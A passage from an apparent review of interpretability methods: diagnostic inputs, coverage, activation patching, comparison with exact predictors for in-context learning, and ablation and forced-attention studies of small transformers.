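| Candidate | Facts supplied | Accuracy with 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | The same fact, `xy=z` | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | The reversed fact, `yx=z` | 92% | 98% | 99% |
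| Identity recognition | A fact that reveals `x` or `y` as the identity | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | Facts that share `x` on the left or `y` on the right | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | Three facts that chain together | 65% | 60.2% | 40% |

The model is nearly perfect on the first three sets and weak on associativity. The cancellation result is less clear, because 97% is the best result across eight sequence lengths. The cancellation set also allowed a third way to answer. When Todd and colleagues used sequences of this kind in later interventions, the identity rule could also solve some of the final queries.

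*Quasigroups* provide a cleaner test of cancellation. They obey the cancellation law but need not be associative or have an identity. With neither form of copying available, the model's overall accuracy on quasigroups never exceeded about 50%, but it reached 100% at around 50 facts on the sequences where cancellation leaves a single answer. The model had trained only on groups, so this is good evidence that it learned cancellation as a general rule.

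Apart from commutative copying, every candidate for these sets is correct whenever it applies, so these candidates don't contradict each other as those for the parentheses strings do. They differ in which inputs they apply to. High accuracy on the identity set therefore shows that the model can answer without copying, but not that it uses the identity rule when a copy is available. If the sequence contained the false fact `dp=j` instead of `dp=p`, the two would conflict, because copying would predict `j` and identity recognition would predict `p`.

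### Coverage is not attribution

Todd and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of sequences that a candidate could solve. They wrote each candidate as a Python program and ran the five programs in a fixed order, giving each one only the sequences that the earlier ones had not solved. They used 2,000 random training sequences and 2,000 hold-out sequences on which neither form of copying was possible, and averaged coverage over sequences of different lengths.

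| Candidate, in order of application | Training sequences | Hold-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | Excluded |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | Excluded |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All five together | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| *Model's accuracy* | *92.4%* | *87.3%* |

The individual shares in this table depend on the order of the programs, so they are not a breakdown of how the model gets its answers. Suppose candidate A solves queries 1 to 7 out of ten, and B solves queries 4 to 9. If A goes first, A gets 70% and B gets 20%. If B goes first, B gets 60% and A gets 30%. The total is 90% either way. Copying has the largest share of the training sequences partly because it went first, and the model might solve some of those sequences in another way. A more informative report would give the number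 of queries each candidate solves in total, the number only that candidate solves, and the overlap between candidates. In this example, A solves three queries that B can't, B solves two that A can't, and both solve four.

Coverage also describes what a program could do, whether or not the model does it. Associativity covers 16.9% of the hold-out sequences, but the model solved only about 60% of the sequences designed for associativity, and a smaller share of the long ones.

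This makes the unexplained part larger than the 2.6-point gap between total coverage and the model's accuracy, because the sequences the candidates cover needn't be the ones the model solves. Identity recognition and cancellation together cover 67.8%. If the model solved all of those and 60% of the associative ones, its accuracy would be about 78%, and the remaining nine or so points must come from sequences no candidate covers. Some of them may come from partial cancellation, which isn't on the list of candidates, since a model that has narrowed the answer down to two letters will guess correctly half the time.

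The programs can also contain errors. The paper's appendix includes an illustrative identity check that collects facts like `xe=x` in one list and facts like `ex=x` in another, then joins the lists with Python's `or`. That operator returns only the first list whenever it isn't empty, so the check would fail to recognise `d` as an identity in the example above. The printed check for commutative copying tests whether the reversed fact is present but not whether its answer is right, and in a dihedral group that answer can be wrong. The project distributes its optimised code separately, so these errors may not affect the published shares. Testing each candidate program on cases with known answers before using it can help catch such errors.

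Overall accuracy is even less informative about the individual procedures. In a comparison of architectures, a four-layer model and an eight-layer model both scored 99.4% on held-out sequences, but they scored 85.9% and 51.6%, respectively, on the associativity set.

### The copying head

To find out whether the model really copies, Todd and colleagues used activation patching. They patched each head's output at the final `=` sign from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it was impossible, and measured the *indirect effect*:

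$$\text{IE} = P(\text{copied answer} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{copied answer} \mid \text{not patched}).$$

Head 3.6, in the last layer, had an average effect of 0.91 over 200 sequences, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The same head stood out for commutative copying, with an average effect of 0.48.

The head's errors are the most convincing evidence that it copies answers rather than computing products. In cyclic groups, where order never matters, the letter that the head promoted most was the correct answer in 97% of the commutative cases. In dihedral groups this fell to 32.5%, but the head still promoted the letter it attended to 97% of the time. When the researchers inserted a false duplicate of the query's fact alongside the true one, the head attended to both answers and promoted both. A head that copies must promote a wrong letter when it attends to one, which computing the product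 would not explain.

One head produces these wrong answers, and the rest of the model can correct them. On queries that contain an identity element, the same head also attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and lowers that letter's score. Another head raises the scores of both letters in the query, so the correct letter ends up with the highest score. Todd and colleagues tested this by shifting the last layer's attention output along a direction that separates identity queries from others. On 5,000 ordinary queries, the shift made the model output one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that presented the left-hand letter as the identity, the model output the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it output the left-hand letter 79.6% of the time.

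Cancellation involves several heads, so the researchers trained a projection to find the part of the activations that holds the set of eliminated letters. Swapping that part between sequences produced the predicted answer only about 75% of the time. Identity queries accounted for 99.9% of the failures, and without them the success rate was nearly perfect. The model therefore seems to solve identity queries by a separate mechanism, even when cancellation would also give the answer. The coverage figures couldn't have shown this. The researchers ran these interventions on one representative model, although other training runs had similar learning curves.

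### Earlier designs from linguistics

Linguists have long studied how children learn to turn statements into questions. English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can't swim does bark" becomes "Does the dog that can't swim bark?" A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, would give "Can't the dog that swim does bark?" Both rules work on most sentences that children hear.

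In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks on questions that fit both rules and tested them on sentences where the rules differ. They removed test sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could choose the right one by matching it to the subject. Most networks dropped or confused words, so they rarely produced the exact sentence that either rule predicts. The researchers therefore scored only the first word, which for most networks was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time. In one architecture, the share of outputs that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% across networks that differed only in their random seed.

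Testing for only two candidates may not be enough. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained networks on speech addressed to children and compared six versions of each question. The networks most often preferred the pattern "Can't the dog that can't swim bark?", which neither rule produces and which a two-way test would have missed. Yedetore and colleagues also noted that a rule that moves the *last* auxiliary would have passed their test, though this didn't matter because their models failed it. McCoy and colleagues' training data excludes that rule because it contains questions where the last auxiliary belongs to a clause that modifies the object.

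Transformers first appeared to follow the simpler rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that they chose the main auxiliary in a median of 0.03% of test sentences, with almost no variation between seeds. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that this depends on the training setup. They kept the question examples fixed and changed only the sentences in an accompanying copying task. All 50 seeds failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule when none of those sentences had a clause interrupting the main one, but the models strongly favoured the rule when all of them did. Runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0%, while others kept oscillating. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) still describes the computational results as mixed and dependent on how researchers set up the task.

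*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a well-known diagnostic set for language models. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In MNLI, a standard training set for this task, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise usually follows from it (2,158 examples against 261). A model could therefore learn to check for shared words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The chef thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the chef".

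HANS has 30,000 examples, half of which support such shortcuts and half of which contradict them. Its verbs all appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. In a check of the examples' difficulty, linguists scored 97% and crowd workers 76%, with the crowd workers about equally accurate on both halves. Four models, including the transformer BERT, scored nearly 100% on the examples that support the shortcuts and mostly below 10% on those that contradict them. Most did well after training on similar examples, so the failures came largely from the original training data. But BERT then scored 0% on one kind of passive sentence withheld from the added training, which suggests that it had replaced one shortcut with another.

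Later work found that a single fine-tuned BERT model is not representative of others. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times. The resulting models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but between 0% and 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar spread. Over three seeds, ordinary fine-tuned BERT averaged 9.5% on the examples that contradict the shared-word shortcut, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

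## Comparing the model's outputs with exact predictors

The diagnostic inputs so far required a single answer, such as True, False or a letter. On other tasks, a candidate algorithm predicts a probability for every possible answer, so almost any input can help distinguish two candidates. For example, both may predict that `B` is the most likely next symbol, but one may give it a probability of 60% and the other 80%.

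The researcher measures how far the model's predictions are from those of each reference predictor, and repeats this for copies of the model saved during training (*checkpoints*) and for models trained on different data. The results show which candidate comes closest under which conditions. Most studies of this kind concern *in-context learning*, in which a model infers a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

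### In-context linear regression

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trace this line of work to Garg and colleagues (2022), who trained a transformer to predict $y$ for a new $x$ after seeing a series of pairs $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$. In each sequence, $y = w \cdot x$ for a random hidden vector $w$. For new values of $w$, the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares was close to zero.

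Other procedures also do well on this task. Akyürek and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, considered three candidates:

- Least squares chooses the $w$ that minimises the squared errors on the examples.
- Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, which pulls $w$ towards zero and helps when the examples are noisy.
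- Gradient descent starts from $w = 0$ and reduces the squared errors in small steps.

On the one-dimensional examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, least squares gives $w = 6/5$ and predicts 3.6 for the query $x = 3$. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = 6/6 = 1$ and predicts 3. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from $w = 0$ with step size 0.1, gives $w = 0.6$ and predicts 1.8. But a single step of size 1/6 gives the same prediction as ridge regression, and many small steps lead to the least-squares prediction. "Gradient descent" is therefore too vague to serve as a candidate until the researcher specifies the size and number of steps.

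In these experiments the transformer had no fixed set of tasks to memorise. Raventós and colleagues (2023) drew all their training sequences from a fixed set of $D$ vectors, and varied $D$, the *task diversity*. A model could now store the $D$ vectors and work out which of them the examples fit. The reference predictor for this strategy, called dMMSE, averages the stored vectors with weights

$$p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right),$$

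where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in $y$. Models trained on few vectors behaved like dMMSE. Models trained on many behaved like ridge regression, which also works on vectors outside the training set.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets this result by treating dMMSE and ridge regression as the same Bayesian calculation with different priors. The dMMSE prior contains only the $D$ training vectors, while the ridge prior covers the whole distribution they came from. Ridge regression is optimal under this wider prior, though some earlier studies called it "non-Bayesian" because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Researchers also later stopped assuming that one predictor describes a model throughout training.

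### Distances between probability distributions

A regression model outputs one number, so the squared difference is a natural distance. For probability distributions, researchers usually compute the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Between a reference predictor $P$ and a model $Q$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. The divergence is zero if the distributions match, and grows as the model gives less probability to outputs that the reference predictor makes likely. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value, so a study should state the direction it uses.

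Markov chains are a convenient test case. A Markov chain produces a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. A *transition matrix* lists these probabilities. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ chains, without labeling which chain produced each sequence.

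The four candidates combine two choices. The first is whether the model counts single symbols (one-point statistics, or unigrams) or adjacent pairs (two-point statistics, or bigrams). The second is whether it *generalises*, by estimating probabilities from the sequence alone, or *memorises*, by using the sequence to identify the training chain and retrieving that chain's transition matrix. Gibson, Cui and Reddy also use these four candidates in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, where they call them 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem.

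Suppose the sequence so far is `ABABABBA` and the training set had two equally common chains. Chain X switches to the other symbol 90% of the time and chain Y does so 30% of the time, so both produce `A` and `B` equally often in the long run. The model gives `B` a probability of 0.75.

| Candidate | Calculation | Probability of `B` | KL divergence from candidate to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Count the symbols, adding one to each count: (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) | 0.50 | 0.144 |
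| 2-Gen | Count what followed `A`, adding one to each count: (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.80 | 0.007 |
| 1-Mem | Symbol counts fit both chains equally: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.054 |
| 2-Mem | Pairs make X about 104 times as likely as Y: 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.066 |

For 2-Gen, the divergence is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.25) \approx 0.052 - 0.045 = 0.007$. This makes 2-Gen the nearest candidate, but a model that averaged 1-Mem and 2-Mem equally would also give `B` a probability of about 0.75. Because a single prediction is weak evidence, researchers average the divergence over many sequences.

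### Competition between the four candidates

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten symbols. They began with two tests that don't need reference predictors. In the first, they shuffled a sequence, which destroys the information in its pairs but preserves the symbol counts. Shuffling should change the predictions much more if the model uses pairs. In the second, which detects memorising, they gave the model sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

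The two scores divided the combinations of training time and data diversity into four regions, or *phases*, and KL divergences to the four reference predictors supported the same division. The models memorised when trained on few chains and generalised when trained on many. They came to rely on pairs given enough training and diversity.

Near the boundaries between phases, more than one candidate may contribute. Park and colleagues therefore fitted a weighted average of the four predictors to each checkpoint. The weights were non-negative, summed to one, and minimised the squared difference from the model's predictions. With 64 training chains, most of the weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, and after about 1,000 steps it began to drift towards 2-Mem.

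Park and colleagues describe the fits as almost perfect, with a KL divergence near zero. Weights fitted only on sequences from training chains also predicted the model's performance on new chains, including a sudden improvement and a later decline. This second result is more persuasive, because a weighted average has some freedom to fit any model.

The decline occurs because 2-Mem predicts the training chains better than 2-Gen, so further training favours 2-Mem, which predicts new chains badly. Researchers call this decline the *transience* of in-context learning. The model's error on the training chains changes smoothly throughout, so the error curve alone does not reveal the change of algorithm.

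The phase boundaries depend on the setup. Quadrupling the model's width raised the number of chains needed for a 2-Gen phase from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues infer that a wider model learns the memorising algorithms faster. With two symbols instead of ten, 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. When each token encoded the latest transition as well as the current symbol, the 1-Mem phase disappeared. A claim such as "transformers generalise above 64 chains" therefore applies only to a particular architecture and type of data.

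### A Bayesian account of the boundary

Memorising fits the training data better, so it is puzzling that a model would generalise first. Wurgaft and colleagues propose an explanation that also predicts when the model will switch to memorising. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and a task of predicting the next ball drawn from an urn from the previous draws. Each training set contained $D$ tasks, such as $D$ urns with different mixtures of balls.

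They used two reference predictors. The memorising predictor $M$ averages over the $D$ training tasks according to how well each fits the sequence. The generalising predictor $G$ does the same over the whole distribution of possible tasks, which for urns amounts to counting the balls seen so far and adding one to each count. To place a model $h$ between them, Wurgaft and colleagues computed a *relative distance*,

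$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right),$$

where $d$ is a symmetrised KL divergence or a Euclidean distance, depending on the task. A model identical to $G$ scores 0 and one identical to $M$ scores 1. Maps of this score over task diversity and training time showed two regions, with a rapid change between them.

Wurgaft and colleagues then modelled training as a rational learner's choice between two hypotheses. The learner starts with a preference for the simpler predictor and revises it as evidence accumulates. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of $M$ are

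$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right).$$

$L_G$ and $L_M$ are the predictors' average losses on the training tasks. $K_G$ and $K_M$ measure their complexity, which the researchers estimated as the smallest file size they got by compressing each predictor's code and data. The model's predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$ on $M$ and the rest on $G$.

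Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates. $M$ has to store all $D$ tasks, so it is more complex than $G$, and the formula puts most of the weight on $G$. As $N$ grows, the better fit of $M$ outweighs its complexity. The crossover comes when $\eta = 0$, which gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the value in brackets would quadruple the training time needed to reach the crossover. Higher diversity increases the complexity gap and makes the two predictors more alike, so the formula predicts that $N^*$ grows faster than linearly with $D$. The measured times for the urn task followed this prediction over most of the range, but the last two deviated from it. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the deviation to the fading effect of their learning-rate schedule.

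For each map, they fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, across checkpoints from 11 training runs. The fitted formula also predicted the model's outputs under conditions they had left out of the fit. Over 72 maps with different widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, the mean $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. These are strong results for so few parameters, but the rank correlation only shows that the predictions come in the right order, so the predicted probabilities for the urns could still be wrong.

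Wider models had a lower fitted $\beta$, which means a smaller penalty for complexity. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that width favours memorising. But the analysis covers only sequences from the training tasks and leaves out the start of training, when neither predictor describes the model well.

The urn results also conflict with an earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues that, at high diversity, further training only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift back towards memorising even at high diversity. Their formula still allows lasting generalisation, because $N^*$ can approach infinity when the two predictors have almost the same loss.

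### Two thresholds and four circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy returned to Markov chains with ten symbols. They trained two-layer transformers on 8 to 1,024 chains, for a million steps each, and compared the checkpoints with the four predictors. They measured distance as the average of two KL divergences, one on sequences from the training chains and one on sequences from new chains. Both are necessary because 2-Mem and 2-Gen are hard to tell apart on a long sequence from a training chain, where 2-Mem finds the right chain and 2-Gen estimates nearly the same probabilities. On a new chain, 2-Mem can only use the training chains' transition matrices, which are wrong for that chain.

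Models started out closest to 1-Gen regardless of the number of chains. Their later behavior depended on the two thresholds of data diversity mentioned earlier. Below about 94 chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Between about 94 and 7,000, they moved to 2-Gen and later to 2-Mem. Above about 7,000, they jumped abruptly to 2-Gen, which should last indefinitely.

The lower threshold appears to depend on which mechanism develops first. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained models from 64 random seeds on 94 chains, and each model either reached 2-Gen early or failed to reach it within 50,000 steps. They attribute this to competition, in which the mechanism that already predicts better receives more of the training signal, and this slows the other. Two experiments support this explanation. Reducing the learning rate of one attention step required by 2-Gen roughly doubled the threshold.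 Telling the model which chain produced each sequence, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold.

These experiments are hard to explain by loss and complexity alone. Changing the learning rate of one component moved the boundary, even though it doesn't change the loss or compressed size of any reference predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues might be able to fit the shift afterwards by adjusting their formula's three parameters, but they could not have predicted it from the formula.

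The upper threshold is less certain because no finite training run can show that a model will never memorise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy measured how long 2-Gen lasted before the training loss fell below the lowest loss 2-Gen can achieve. This time increased steeply with $K$, and the fitted curve goes to infinity near 7,000 chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains the models had memorised put the threshold at about 5,000. The researchers suggest that beyond the threshold the model lacks the capacity to store and retrieve the chains.

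They also traced the circuit behind each phase by ablating the internal connections one at a time and keeping those whose ablation substantially changed the predictions.

| Phase | Main steps of the traced circuit |
|---|---|
| 1-Gen | The first attention layer averages all the symbols so far, and the first MLP layer converts the average into a prediction |
| 1-Mem | The first attention layer computes the same average, and both MLP layers use it with the current symbol to retrieve stored transition probabilities |
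| 2-Gen | The first attention layer adds the previous symbol to each position. The second attends to positions whose previous symbol matches the current one, and averages the symbols there |
| 2-Mem | The first layer encodes each adjacent pair. The second attention layer averages these codes into a "task vector", and the second MLP layer uses it with the current symbol to retrieve stored transition probabilities |

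The 2-Gen circuit is an *induction head*, a common pattern in which a model finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what came next. Given `ABABABBA`, it matches the final `A` to the three earlier ones and reads the symbol after each, which is `B` every time.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy tested the circuits by disabling all the other connections at once. In the models the researchers had traced, the circuits alone reproduced most of the behaviour. But 2-Mem models trained on 64 or 128 chains needed many more connections, so the simple circuit describes them only partly. When the researchers patched the task vector from one sequence into another in these models, the model predicted from the donor sequence's chain, as expected.

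### Choosing how much of the past to use

Sometimes the best predictor differs from one input to the next. Deora and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of order-1 Markov chains, where the next symbol depends only on the current one, and order-3 chains, where it depends on the last three. They drew a new chain for each training sequence, so the model could not rely on memorised chains.

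They then tested the model on unseen order-1 and order-3 chains, and computed the KL divergence between its prediction for the next symbol and four references: the uniform distribution and predictors based on bigram, trigram and tetragram counts from the sequence. (Tetragram counts record how often each symbol followed each group of three.) After enough training, the model was closest to the bigram predictor on order-1 chains and to the tetragram predictor on order-3 chains.

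The order-1 result is more informative. Every order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so a model that always used tetragrams would still give the right probabilities on a very long sequence. On a shorter one, its estimates would be noisier because it would divide the same data among more distributions. With three symbols, a bigram predictor estimates three distributions and a tetragram predictor estimates 27. The model avoided this extra noise by using the simpler statistics when they were sufficient.

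Deora and colleagues explain the choice with Bayes' rule. The order-3 hypothesis can fit many more sequences, so it assigns less probability to a typical order-1 sequence than the order-1 hypothesis does. They found the same preference with order-1 and order-2 chains, in linear regression, and with sequences from probabilistic grammars. They also prompted GPT-4 with examples that fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits", and its answers consistently followed the simpler rule.

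If they had averaged over both kinds of chain, the model would have seemed to lie between the bigram and tetragram predictors. A researcher should therefore calculate the distances separately for each type of input before combining them. Fitting one set of weights per checkpoint, as Park and colleagues did, can hide the same kind of switching, although large errors on individual sequences would reveal it.

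### When the nearest predictor misleads

A distance can only distinguish candidates that make different predictions on the test inputs. With many training chains, 1-Gen and 1-Mem both gave every symbol nearly the same probability, so Gibson, Cui and Reddy's early checkpoints resembled both. This similarity may also explain why results disagree about the start of training. Park and colleagues' retrieval test classified models trained on data of medium diversity as memorising at first, but their weighted averages for 64 chains, like Gibson, Cui and Reddy's distances, pointed to 1-Gen.

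The length of the test sequences also matters. With 128 training chains, 2-Mem approaches its best performance after about 100 symbols, while 2-Gen takes about 10,000 to become comparable. On sequences from the training chains, a few hundred symbols therefore separate the two much better than tens of thousands would. The researcher can check in advance how well a given length separates the reference predictors by computing the distances between them. If these distances are small, the relative distance $d_{\text{rel}}$ is unreliable, because it divides by $d(G, M)$.

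The nearest candidate can also be a poor match. A model halfway between $G$ and $M$ has a relative distance of 0.5, but so does a model that resembles neither and is equally far from both. Absolute distances distinguish these cases, especially when compared with the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average answer. Wurgaft and colleagues report both kinds of distance.

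*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an example of a model using a strategy that was not among the initial candidates. The researchers designed a task that a model could solve either from the context or by recalling information stored in its weights. After long training, the model settled on an unexpected strategy that combined the two.

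Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, found a candidate that fits only approximately. They trained small transformers to assign a point to one of two classes after seeing labelled examples, and compared the model's output with the exact log-likelihood ratio, the best possible basis for the decision. When the classes differed in their averages, the correlation was 0.86, and the model was right 78.3% of the time, against 84.6% for the exact predictor. When they shifted the data much further than in training, the correlation fell to 0.57. They conclude that the model had learned an approximation suited to its training range. However, their exact predictor used the true parameters of each task, while the model had to estimate them from examples. Even an ideal learner would therefore be somewhat less accurate than this predictor, so a predictor limited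 to the same examples would be a fairer reference.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. In a second task, the classes differed in the spread of their points. The Pearson correlation between the model's output and the log-likelihood ratio was 0.60, but the rank correlation was 0.98, and the model's accuracy was 83.0%, against 84.0% for the exact predictor. The model ranked the cases almost exactly right, but its outputs were on a different scale. Whether this counts as a match depends on whether the candidate algorithm specifies the probabilities or only the decisions.

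A few extreme predictions can dominate KL divergence. When Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a model on chains with sparse transition matrices, the training loss indicated 2-Mem but the divergence did not. They suspect that the 2-Mem predictor makes extreme predictions on new chains, which the model does not copy. Reporting the divergences separately for training chains and new chains would reveal such cases.

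Even a perfect match between a model's outputs and a predictor's doesn't determine which internal steps the model uses. Gibson, Cui and Reddy studied models whose second attention layer could only spread its attention evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. The usual four phases, including 2-Gen, still appeared when the residual stream had about as many dimensions as there are symbol pairs (100 for ten symbols). A vector of that size can hold the frequency of every pair, and the final MLP layer can read out the frequencies of the pairs that begin with the current symbol.

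An induction head and this averaging circuit can therefore produce the same 2-Gen predictions, so no output distance can distinguish them. Their attention patterns differ, because an induction head attends mostly to the positions that follow earlier copies of the current symbol. But attention patterns are weak evidence, as the parentheses models showed, so confirming which circuit produces the predictions requires an intervention.

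## Intervening on the model's internal values

Ablation, the simplest intervention, can separate equally accurate models into two groups before anyone has proposed an algorithm for either. The sorting study by Gatmiry and colleagues starts with ablation, then uses more precise interventions to find out what the removed component did.

### Removing an attention layer

The task is to sort a list of distinct whole numbers. The model reads the list and a separator token, then writes the numbers from smallest to largest. At each step it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. In most experiments, the training lists had 16 numbers, drawn from a range such as 1 to 128 or 1 to 256.

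The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, although one attention layer is enough for this task. They had no positional encodings (extra inputs that indicate each token's position). The researchers kept the order of the training data fixed, varied only the initial weights, and trained each model until its error was close to zero.

They then removed the second attention layer from each trained model and kept everything else, including the MLP layer after it. The models fell into two tight clusters, one that still sorted every list correctly and one that sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer instead reduced accuracy to zero in every model. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model *single-stage* if it can sort without the second attention layer and *two-stage* if it can't. In one set of 100 seeds, 26% of the models were two-stage.

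These labels describe what a model depends on but don't fully specify an algorithm. Two models with the same label could still sort in different ways, and the ablation doesn't show what the second attention layer contributes.

Without their second attention layer, most two-stage models still made every prediction correctly when the *gap*, the difference between the number just written and the next one, was 1, but they failed at larger gaps. In one analysis, accuracy levelled off at about 70% for a gap of 10 and stayed near zero for a gap of 50. Even at a gap of 1, accuracy depended on the numbers, rising from near chance for small ones to almost 100% above 250. The overall score of zero did not reflect these differences because one wrong number makes the whole list count as wrong.

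### Forcing attention onto a chosen number

Gatmiry and colleagues tested what each layer controls by forcing its attention onto a number they chose instead of the correct next number. The intervention succeeded if the model then output the chosen number.

The first attention layer can affect the answer through the second attention layer, or through the residual stream and the MLP layers without passing through the second attention layer. To isolate the second route, the researchers forced the first layer's attention but gave the second attention layer its original input. In a separate test, they forced the second layer's attention. They ran both tests on 23 two-stage models trained with numbers from 1 to 512, using lists of 32 numbers.

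At a gap of 1, the success rates varied widely between models, and on about 20% of the inputs either intervention alone could change the answer to the chosen number. At a gap of 10 the bypass had much less influence, and at 20 it had almost none. Forcing the second layer's attention still worked nearly 100% of the time at both gaps. As in the ablations, the first layer can often handle small gaps by itself, and the second takes over as the gaps grow.

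At intermediate gaps, the two layers seem to work together. The second attends to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, and the first only about 86%. Gatmiry and colleagues suspected that the first layer supplies a rough upper bound, which narrows the second layer's search. They tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to various numbers while the model looked for the successor of 250. The second layer's attention usually peaked between 250 and the forced number. The peak moved up as the forced number increased, but levelled off at around 300. The pattern broke down when the forced number was very close to 250, so this explanation doesn't cover the smallest gaps.

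### Where each solution fails

Single-stage and two-stage models both sort 16 numbers perfectly, but only the two-stage models remain almost perfect on much longer lists. The cause is probably that longer lists have smaller gaps between neighboring values. When a list contains $K$ of the numbers from 1 to $N$, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With $N = 256$, it is about 15 for 16 numbers, 2 for 128 numbers and exactly 1 for all 256. Small gaps are rare in short training lists, and a single-stage model trained on such lists fails on runs of consecutive integers even when the list is short.

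Attention patterns fit this explanation. At the training length, the first layer of a single-stage model gives noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers, compared with about 1.5 in a two-stage model. On lists eight times as long, the figures rise to 8.7 and 3.1. The later parts of a single-stage model then have to choose among more numbers that lie closer together.

Not every model that sorts with one attention layer fails this way. Single-stage models trained on 64 numbers could sort consecutive integers, though models trained on longer lists were worse at large gaps. In one experiment where Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every model was single-stage and handled long lists.

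The researchers could also control which solution a model learned. They normally drew the initial weights of both layers with a standard deviation of 0.01. When they raised the second layer's to 0.013, all 100 models were two-stage, and when they raised the first layer's to 0.012 instead, none were. Nearly all models were single-stage with numbers up to 64, but most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Widening the embeddings made two-stage models less common, from all of them at 32 dimensions to none at 80.

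The relationship between layers and generalisation reversed on a related task, finding the smallest number in a list that may contain duplicates. Here the single-stage models did better on longer lists. The two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow.

Single-stage models had more trouble with duplicates. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$ before the softmax, and each of $n$ copies of the next-smallest number has a score of $a_2$. The minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if $e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}$, or $a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$. Ten copies require a margin of 2.3, and a hundred require 4.6. A second layer may help produce such margins, but the researchers did not test this.

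A third task was to pay an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 10 and a target of 27, the model would write the remainders 17, 7, 2, 1 and 0. After the second attention layer was removed, the models' accuracies no longer formed two clusters but were spread across a wide range. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, though the relationship was weaker than in sorting. For this task, reporting each model's accuracy after the ablation is better than forcing the model into one of two classes.

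### Swapping a named variable

Ablation and forced attention can show which components a model depends on and what they influence. But these methods and prefix patching usually can't show that a component holds a particular quantity, such as a sum. An *interchange intervention* tests for the quantity itself, because the researcher predicts the exact answer the model should give after the component's activation is swapped for the one from another input.

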